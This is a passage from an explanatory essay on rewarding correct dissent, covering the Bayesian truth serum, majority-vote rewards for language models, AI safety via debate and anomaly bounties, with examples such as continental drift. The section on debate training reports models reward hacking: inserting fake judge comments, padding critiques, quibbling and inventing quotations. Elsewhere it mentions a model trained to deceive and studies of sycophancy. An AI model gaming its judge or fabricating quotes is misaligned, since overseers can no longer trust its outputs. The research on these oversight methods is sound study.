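Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share (low predictions pull it down more than they would an ordinary average), and *p*ⱼ is the respondent's prediction for answer *j*. The first term, the information score, is positive if her answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero if her prediction was exactly right and negative otherwise.

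In the Philadelphia survey, the information score is ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34 for "no" and ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14 for "yes". If everyone predicted that 75% would answer "yes", each person also loses 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction. The payments then add up to zero, so in effect the 65% who answered "yes" pay the 35% who answered "no".

Honest answers are rewarded because a person's own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania expects more "no" votes than people who have never heard of the place do. She should therefore expect "no" to be more common than people predict on average, and answer "no". The same reasoning leads a sincere yes voter to say yes. Prelec proved that in a large enough group, answering honestly is each person's best strategy if everyone else answers honestly.

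*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from lists where a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and people whose pay depended on the scores made fewer such claims. This is good evidence that the payments make people more honest, though people can still be wrong when they answer honestly.

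### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that the surprisingly popular answer is also the one most likely to be true. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but don't know which case they are in, so their predictions all fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the average prediction. "No" is therefore more common than people predicted, and Philadelphia is not the capital. A majority vote gives the wrong answer here no matter how many people vote.

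Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which ideal reasoners vote the same way with the same confidence, even though the correct answers differ. One asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
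| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

The proof that the rule works makes much the same idealised assumptions about people and their evidence as the proof for markets that close without a verdict. It also assumes a very large number of respondents who know how people would vote in each case, and that at least some of them vote for the wrong answer. The rule still works under some departures from these assumptions, such as when people consider only the case they find likelier when making their predictions. But if they have no idea what others think and all guess 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer, as the economist Aurélien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*.

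### Tests on people

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items in four subjects. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote.

| Subject | Respondents | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 116 people in three groups at MIT and Princeton | 50 per group | 48% fewer errors |
| General knowledge | 39 online workers | 80 | 14% fewer errors |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 | Best method, but not by a significant margin |
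| Prices of 20th-century art | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT students | 90 per group | Removed a bias towards low prices |

The choice of questions helped the rule. Every item about capitals named the state's largest city, which invites the kind of mistake the rule can correct. The researchers also picked general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them, but the gain there was small, probably because respondents had little idea how others would answer. The average predicted split was between 40% and 60% for 81% of those questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* suggests that the dermatologists gained little because they were all experts, which left less difference in knowledge for the rule to exploit. The same problem could arise on a panel of scientists.

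The art study is the closest to scientific dissent. Everyone knows that most paintings are cheap, so a voter who doesn't recognise a painting sensibly guesses low. Tallying the votes then counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high verdict from 50% to about 25%. Experts who all doubt a new theory because most new theories fail may be making the same mistake as a group, even if each is being reasonable.

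Forecasts have been a harder test. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies, meaning they committed to a method of analysis beforehand.

| Forecasts | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
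| 110 US election races, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, respondents who called themselves experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| The same races, respondents who did best on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule came out ahead among people who had shown they knew the subject, but only by two to seven correct forecasts per study. An earlier test on football had found it less accurate than majority vote, even among self-described experts. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three of Rutchick and colleagues' studies. Results are more encouraging for questions that already have an answer. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule to ranking items. In an experiment with online workers, the extended rule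 beat standard voting methods even when respondents supplied only a little information about what others would say.

### Continental drift in a survey

A yes-or-no survey would miss the dissenter in the running example, because she gives drift only a 30% chance of being true and so votes no with everyone else. But the proof also covers votes with a lower cutoff, so an organiser could ask geologists whether drift has at least a 15% chance of being true, and how many of their colleagues will say yes.

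Suppose every geologist gives continental drift a probability of either 5% or 30%, depending on the evidence they have seen. If drift is true, 20% of them have seen evidence good enough for 30%, and if it is false, 3% have. Suppose they all know these two rates. Those at 5% should predict that about 4% of their colleagues will give the higher probability, and those at 30% should predict about 8%. If drift is true, 20% give the higher probability, but the average prediction is under 5%. The rule then correctly selects drift, even though every geologist surveyed thinks it is probably false.

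The payments to a dissenter also come close to those of a scoring rule that waits for the truth:

| | Information score, no resolution | Logarithmic score against a 5% consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Drift is true | +1.50 | +1.79 |
| Drift is false | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Expected by someone who believes 30% | +0.26 | +0.32 |

If she hid her opinion and voted with the majority, she would expect to lose about 0.05. Under these assumptions, Wegener could have collected his reward in 1930 without waiting for the sea-floor data.

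The method relies most on the assumption that geologists know how common dissent would be if drift were true and how common it would be if drift were false. They had no way of knowing how many colleagues would find Wegener's fossils convincing in either case. A survey that included South Africans might well have found more support for drift than American geologists expected. But if the surprise came only from Americans not knowing what people thought in Johannesburg, it would have been just as large had drift been false.

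The rule could have wrongly rewarded belief in cold fusion. In April 1989 many believers were relying on the same announcement, so their evidence was far from independent. If physicists had underestimated how many chemists believed it, belief in cold fusion would have been more common than predicted.

The rule cannot correct an error that everyone shares. If all geologists reject continental drift and they predict on average that 95% will, rejection is itself the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues accept that the respondents' information limits the rule, and suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence". The rule can bring out knowledge that a minority already has, such as what some geologists knew about the rocks and fossils, but it could not have supplied the magnetic measurements that convinced Le Pichon.

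### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can easily survey a language model by having it answer the same question dozens of times. The most direct way to turn the results into a reward is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a 2025 method that treats the model's most frequent answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. This is an approval reward in which copies of the model replace the experts.

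*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of majority voting rewarding a wrong answer. Of 32 attempts at a maths problem, 18 reach the same wrong answer, 10 reach the right one and 4 reach other wrong answers. The 18 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each of the 18 a score of +0.88 and each correct attempt −1.13. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

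A truth-serum reward could instead favor the right answer over the popular wrong one. If the average prediction across attempts had been that 70% would give the wrong answer and 20% the right one, the wrong answer's information score would be −0.22 and the right answer's +0.45.

Majority rewards often raise a model's accuracy, since in mathematics its most frequent answer is usually better than a random attempt. But they can also make the model stop giving correct answers that it used to find occasionally. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) used TTRL to train the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Its accuracy on those problems with a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 32.4% to 16.7%, so the extra attempts no longer helped.

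Zhou and colleagues correct for this by rewarding unusual reasoning. An attempt whose answer matches the majority scores between 0.5 and 1, and any other attempt scores between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, attempts score higher when their reasoning differs more from that of the others. Trained this way, the model solved 20.6% of the problems with one attempt and 40.9% within sixteen. But even the least original majority answer scores higher than the most original minority answer, so this reward helps minority answers persist without ever favouring them over the majority answer.

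In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead have a frozen copy of the model read one of the majority's solutions and guide the model's next attempt. They lightly penalise minority solutions that become more likely than they were before training, though they acknowledge that some may be right. On five sets of competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.1%, compared with 31.4% for TTRL and 29.7% before training. These are good results for mathematics, but penalising minority answers is the wrong starting point for rewarding dissent.

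For their own correction, Shen and colleagues train a second model, the rectifier, on solved problems to judge whether a solution is correct. The training gives extra weight to incorrect majority answers and correct minority answers, and the rectifier's reward is a version of the Brier score. On new problems, the rectifier checks the majority answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common answer. If it rejects both, no attempt is rewarded.

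With TTRL, Llama-3.1-8B solved 49% of one set of competition problems in a single attempt and only 50% in 32 attempts. With the rectifier, it solved 75% in 32 attempts, and the share of rewards that matched the truth rose from 61% to 89%. The rectifier had learned from a different set of maths problems, so some of what it learned transferred. An equivalent for science would have to learn from settled disputes, which are scarce, and then judge unresolved ones.

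*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) does not use the vote. Its model, which works with both text and images, creates practice questions similar to the one it faces by choosing each answer first and then drawing a picture to fit it. This improved the model's scores by an average of 7.2% across 17 benchmarks, compared with 0.6% for TTRL. The method requires the model to build a case in which a given answer is true, which it can do for a chart or a diagram but not for a disputed theory about the Earth.

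### The truth serum on language models

The surprisingly popular rule should find the right answer when a model gives it in only a few attempts and predicts in those attempts that most others will differ. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in five open models, sampling 25 answers per question from each. Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor majority vote consistently improved on a single answer. Reversing the rule's choice gave the right answer 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but did no better than chance on the other benchmarks.

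The reversal may be due more to that exam than to the rule, because its compilers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. A more serious problem is that the models make the same mistakes. In one maths benchmark, when several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Their choices were correlated even when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. They were also better at predicting what other models would say than at telling what was true. The tests used models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, well below the best of late 2026, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite evidence that errors become more correlated as models improve.

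Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum as a training reward, which they believe nobody had done before. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached. For each question, the model wrote 64 replies containing an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true", and the formula scored the replies against one another. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead worked about as well.

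The result is promising but fragile. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the same training made little difference on this test for three of the four other models they tried. When they removed the prediction score, the model learned to give the same answer to every question. When they kept only the prediction score, sycophancy fell nearly as much as with the full reward, although that score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Their theory can't explain this, and they suspect that the bonus for rarer answers drives the improvement, partly because another reward with such a bonus but no predictions worked about as well.

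The experiment also tested an easier kind of dissent than disagreement with a field, since the model had to resist one user on questions where it mostly knew the answer already. The reward depends on what the model believes, not on what is true, so if all 64 replies confidently give the same wrong answer, every reply scores zero and training changes nothing. A model that always stated the opposite of what it believed would score as well as an honest one, though training that starts from mostly honest answers is unlikely to produce such a model.

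Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a relative of the truth serum that works on written answers and asks for no predictions. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely another participant's answer *B* is, before and after reading answer *A*. The author of *A* earns

ln P(*B* given *A*) − ln P(*B*),

averaged over the other participants. Informative answers earn more because they help the expert predict what others will write. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then used this reward to recover most of the truthfulness it had lost. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Rewarding the model with the verdicts of a judge of that size, or even of one with 7 billion parameters, worked less well.

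This reward can favour a dissenter who understands other people's mistakes. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so her answer helps the expert predict their answers. The reward does less for a dissenter whose evidence has no bearing on what her colleagues believe. Reading Wegener's case for continental drift, for example, would not have made it much easier to predict what Jeffreys would write.

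## Debate judged on arguments, where one dissenter can win

The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule both count answers, so a dissenter gains only if more people share her view than the group expects. A debate needs only one person arguing for the right answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty.

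If the winner scores +1 and the loser −1, a debater whom the judge picks with probability *w* expects to earn

*w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1.

This formula does not include the number of experts who hold each view. A lone dissenter who persuades the judge earns as much as a debater for the consensus would have, and earns it the same day. The consensus can still influence *w*, because a debater can cite it as evidence and the judge may already believe it. A debate reward is therefore still an approval reward, but the judge hears the case against an answer before approving it.

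Rewarding only the winner works poorly for moderate dissent. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose which answer to defend, so if the question is whether a claim is true, a model that gives it a 30% chance will usually do best to argue that it is false, as the experts do. The organiser can avoid this by asking which probability the evidence supports. Suppose the judge starts at the consensus of 5%. To raise her estimate to 50%, she needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, but evidence about four times as likely is enough to raise it past 17.5%, where 30% becomes closer to her estimate than 5%.

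### Narrowing a dispute

A judge can settle a question she could not answer herself if the debaters narrow it down to something she can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The rules require her to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up in each round and whether that last number is prime.

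The debate stays short because Bob needs to expose only one flaw. The full case for an answer may include thousands of points and counterpoints, but the judge follows only the single path that the two debaters choose as each tries to win. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge sees one answer and no opponent, they can decide only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

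Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but not invent them, so the honest debater had an easier task than it would in most scientific arguments.

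### What has to hold for a correct dissenter to win

Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For a correct dissenter to win, three things have to be true:

1. She can defend the truth more easily than her opponent can defend a falsehood.
2. The dispute narrows to a step that the judge can check.
3. The judge accepts the result of that check even if it contradicts what she already believed.

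A dishonest debater may be able to make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 when they had people debate physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how the debater for the wrong answer could build a long chain of reasoning that the honest debater had no short way to rebut.

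*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into, say, four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picked into four again. His chance of guessing right five times in a row is about one in a thousand.

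Their solution is to have Bob give probabilities instead of choosing a claim to attack. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and she scores more the further off it was in the direction she named. Bob can be certain that Alice's argument fails somewhere and still give each of her four claims a 75% chance of being true. Alice can't find the flaw either, so if she picks a claim at random and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the other time. On average, she gains nothing from the tangled argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities without much more computation than Alice uses, as long as each step splits into only a few claims.

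This protection also hurts honest debaters, because Bob can cast doubt on a true argument too. Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each claim has at most a small probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of failing, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. The conclusion that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4, because it can lose quite a few studies and still hold. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a *ρ* of 10. The honest debater's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for a *ρ* of 4 and 1/10,000 for a *ρ* of 10.

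A correct dissenter with an unstable argument may therefore lose, though a dishonest one can't benefit from the instability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They also corrected the main theorem after finding that an earlier version defined stability wrongly. An older design, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, but it loses the advantage of narrowing.

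Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is pointless if nobody can look at the coin. In the 1920s, the magnetic record of the sea floor was similarly unavailable. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody can do better. However, debate would become useless if the winning strategy were always to say that nothing is certain. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges give probabilities, so they can report low confidence when a debate settles nothing. With this method, a judge could assign a 30% probability to a claim that deserves it.

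Cold fusion would have been easier to debate. Believers could have said that other laboratories had not finished their experiments, but a critic could have pointed out that the neutrons expected from fusion were missing. A judge could have checked that argument in spring 1989 without waiting for months of failed replications.

Judges who share the consensus may favor arguments for it, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to those who show less of this bias on tests. They leave open whether people are good enough judges for debate to work, which researchers have since tested with judges who start out wrong.

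### Judges who start out wrong

The best-known early experiments mostly tested judges who lacked information, not judges with mistaken beliefs. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate reading-comprehension questions about texts that the judges could not see. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had weak effects or none at all when the judge could see all the material, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Some of the early success therefore came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise read.

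Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views on it and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged whether specific claims were true, before and after a three-round exchange with AI. In 448 sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in another 448 a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

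| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both the sceptics and the other judges. But the sceptics had begun almost as accurate as the others, so their general outlook had not made them wrong about most of these claims. A judge who is sure of a mistaken consensus is the hardest to correct. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 61.5% of those with confidence below 40% switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with only 33.3% of those with confidence above 70%.

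In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. They recruited 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and judged it alone. Among people with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

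This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but most of the public knows little about the topics used. Someone who has never thought about supersonic aircraft is less attached to the wrong answer than a geologist who has taught for 30 years that continents stay put. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

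Carro and colleagues then had language models judge the debates, instructing half of them to hold the false belief. The results for these misinformed judges varied widely:

| Judge told to hold a false belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Two of the three became less accurate after hearing the truth defended. They were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some may have been playing a role instead of failing to learn. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

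Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such mixed results. They had a strong model solve a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic built on the same model say whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only from the solver, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.)

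In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's points as if they were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding fits the requirement that the judge check the decisive step. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent objection, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, which is encouraging for a lone dissenter.

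### Training on the judge's verdict

None of those experiments used the verdict to train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

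When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob, she learned to fool the judge by adding fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. More usefully, her accuracy with Bob stayed near its peak as training continued.

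Bob learned to game the judge too. When his criticisms had no length limit, he made them longer and longer and won almost every exchange. Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to between 50 and 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, he learned to quibble with the wording of the problem, because he got more reward whenever Alice lost. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations. A critic rewarded only when the other side loses has a reason to object whether or not the answer is correct, so the judge is the only safeguard against false objections. Debaters who can choose their side, as in the original proposal, have less reason to attack an answer they know is right.

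In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. Bob improved slowly, although he had quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was his only task. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. The problems were mathematical, so the judge could in principle have checked every line. A dissenter may likewise know the truth and still fail to convince a judge.

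### Groups that discuss and then vote

Researchers also use "debate" for systems in which several models discuss a question and then vote or reach agreement. The outcome then depends on how many models support each answer, so a correct minority can lose however good its argument is, as it does under majority-vote rewards.

Carro and colleagues had panels of models discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of the judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges yielded to the majority. In panels of seven copies, 16.5% of correct minority judges abandoned the right answer, while only 8.6% of mistaken minority judges adopted it.

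Mixing different models reversed the pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave way and 27.8% of mistaken ones were corrected. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Human panels did best when members read the debate and then voted independently, which raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, and discussing the debate as a group brought no further gain.

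Groups of models also agree far more readily than groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, and created an agent for each participant that started with that person's initial answer. Among the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85% when the agents ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

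Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups were unanimous, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Social pressure doesn't fully explain the agreement. On the original puzzle, hiding the other agents' messages cut agreement among the chat agents from 87% to 31%, but the reasoning agents still agreed 91% of the time. They mostly reached the same answer separately, so there was often no dissent even without discussion.

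One remedy is to have agents reason in different ways and then compare their reasoning instead of counting votes. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) runs four procedures on each problem. One has a proposer and a critic argue, another divides the problem into smaller goals, a third generates many candidate solutions, and the last reasons straight through. For short-answer questions, a final model reads the reasoning from each procedure and chooses an answer, so an answer that only one procedure found can still win.

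PoTRE's best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 49.9%. On visual puzzles, the procedure that generates many candidates was less accurate on average than the others but solved 14% of the tasks that all the others had missed. A majority vote would have discarded those solutions. For tasks with explicit rules, the final step can also check each candidate against the rules, which gives a lone correct answer a better chance than persuasion alone would.

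### The 1926 symposium

Continental drift got something close to a formal debate in November 1926, when the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on it in New York. The organiser, the Dutch geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured drift, but most of the American speakers did not.

Wegener was right that the continents had moved, but the two forces he suggested as possible causes are far too weak. One came from the Earth's rotation and pushed continents away from the poles, and the other came from the tides and dragged them westward. If the judge of a debate had asked whether Wegener's theory was correct as he stated it, an opponent would have needed only to show that these forces were too weak, and the judge could have checked the calculation. She might well have ruled against Wegener after a fair hearing.

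Wegener would have had a better chance if the question had been only whether the continents had moved, and not also what moved them. A debater trained to win would learn to drop the mechanism and defend only the movement. The geologist Arthur Holmes separated the two questions in his 1944 textbook. He agreed that geologists had discarded the forces Wegener proposed, but thought it more important to decide "whether or not continental drift is a genuine variety of earth movement".

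A small debate took place in the comments on Lemire's blog post *Science is the belief in the ignorance of experts*. Lemire had written that every expert geologist in 1950 would have denied that continents move. A commenter, Andrew Dalke, looked up textbooks from the 1940s and found several that took the idea seriously. The dispute had narrowed to what the textbooks said, which both of them could read for themselves, and Lemire conceded the point.

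Even on the narrower question, Wegener's opponents could have replied that no known force could move a continent. A judge can't look up how heavily that should count against drift, so her prior beliefs would have mattered a great deal. Wegener's best move would have been to attack the alternative. Many geologists explained the matching fossils by supposing that land once joined the continents and then sank beneath the ocean. This sinking also needed a mechanism. One of the textbooks Dalke found, from 1949, states that nobody had explained the forces behind drift but still favors drift over sinking continents.

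Wegener would therefore have done better in a debate where both sides had to defend an answer than in one where a critic only had to find a flaw. His evidence also suited the stability requirement once he left out the mechanism, because the coastlines, rock strata and fossils each supported drift separately, so his case could survive losing one of them. Given what geologists knew in 1926, he would probably have lost a debate on whether drift was true, but he could have won one on whether it deserved a probability of 30% instead of 5%.

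## Credit for pointing out anomalies

This design rewards whoever shows that an observation is real and that it is an anomaly, meaning that the accepted account does not predict or explain it. The claimant need not offer a better theory or say which part of the old one is wrong. For example, the design would not have required Wegener to explain what could move a continent, a question his critics kept asking and he could not answer well.

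Feedback can come sooner because an anomaly is usually easier to check than to explain. Another laboratory can repeat a measurement in months, and another theorist can recalculate what the accepted theory predicts. If a dissenter gives a 30% chance that a second laboratory will reproduce her odd result, and the consensus estimate is 5%, she can gain or lose as many points as on any other claim with those probabilities, but she is scored as soon as the laboratory reports.

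Paying only a fixed bounty for each confirmed anomaly encourages false alarms, though many organisers would find it simpler. If the bounty is $100, someone who submits a hundred claims, each with a 5% chance of being confirmed, expects to collect $500. If the organiser also charges $20 for each claim that fails, the same person expects to lose $1,400. Someone whose hundred claims each have a 30% chance still expects to make $1,600 under the same terms. At these amounts, a claim is worth submitting if it has more than a one-in-six chance of being confirmed.

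### Neptune and Mercury

In the 1840s, astronomers knew Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated that planet's mass and orbit. In 1846, observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted.

Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions. It is an ellipse that slowly rotates, and it rotates 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts after allowing for the other planets. The excess would take about three million years to add up to one full turn. Astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but never found it. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the extra rotation without a new planet.

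Patel uses the anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay to argue that nobody can tell beforehand which research programmes will succeed. An unseen planet was a good guess for Mercury because one had just explained the anomaly in Uranus's orbit. If astronomers couldn't find the proposed planet, Vulcan, a follower of Newton could say it was too small for existing telescopes or hidden by a cloud of dust. Finding either the planet or the dust would have been a triumph for Newton's theory.

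A reward for the right explanation would have paid for Neptune and penalised Vulcan, although the reasoning was much the same. A reward for anomalies would have paid in both cases, because Uranus and Mercury both departed from their predicted paths. It would also have paid much earlier for Mercury, whose discrepancy wasn't explained until 1915. Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb confirmed it in 1882 with a slightly larger figure. If a reward loses 5% of its value each year from 1859, it keeps 31% if paid in 1882 and 6% if paid in 1915. An organiser who had commissioned a check in 1859 could have paid even sooner, since the main evidence was in existing records of Mercury's passages across the Sun.

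The two discoveries were not equally important, since one added a planet to the solar system and the other helped to replace Newton's theory of gravity. But no judge in 1859 could have known that, and waiting to find out would bring back the delay that this design avoids. It is better to pay modestly for the discrepancy at once and leave any larger prize to whoever explains it.

Continental drift would have been harder to judge. Most geologists didn't regard the matching fossils as an anomaly, because they thought sunken land bridges explained them. Wegener's argument against land bridges was a better candidate for credit. Continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge should float. A judge in the 1920s could have checked that argument against gravity measurements and credited him without deciding whether continents move.

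Pons and Fleischmann also claimed to have found an anomaly, more heat than chemistry could account for. A rule that gave credit at the first confirmation would have rewarded them within weeks. But if 60 laboratories look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of seeing it by mistake, on average three will report it. The judge therefore has to count failed replications too, and in May 1989 these already outnumbered the successes.

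### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

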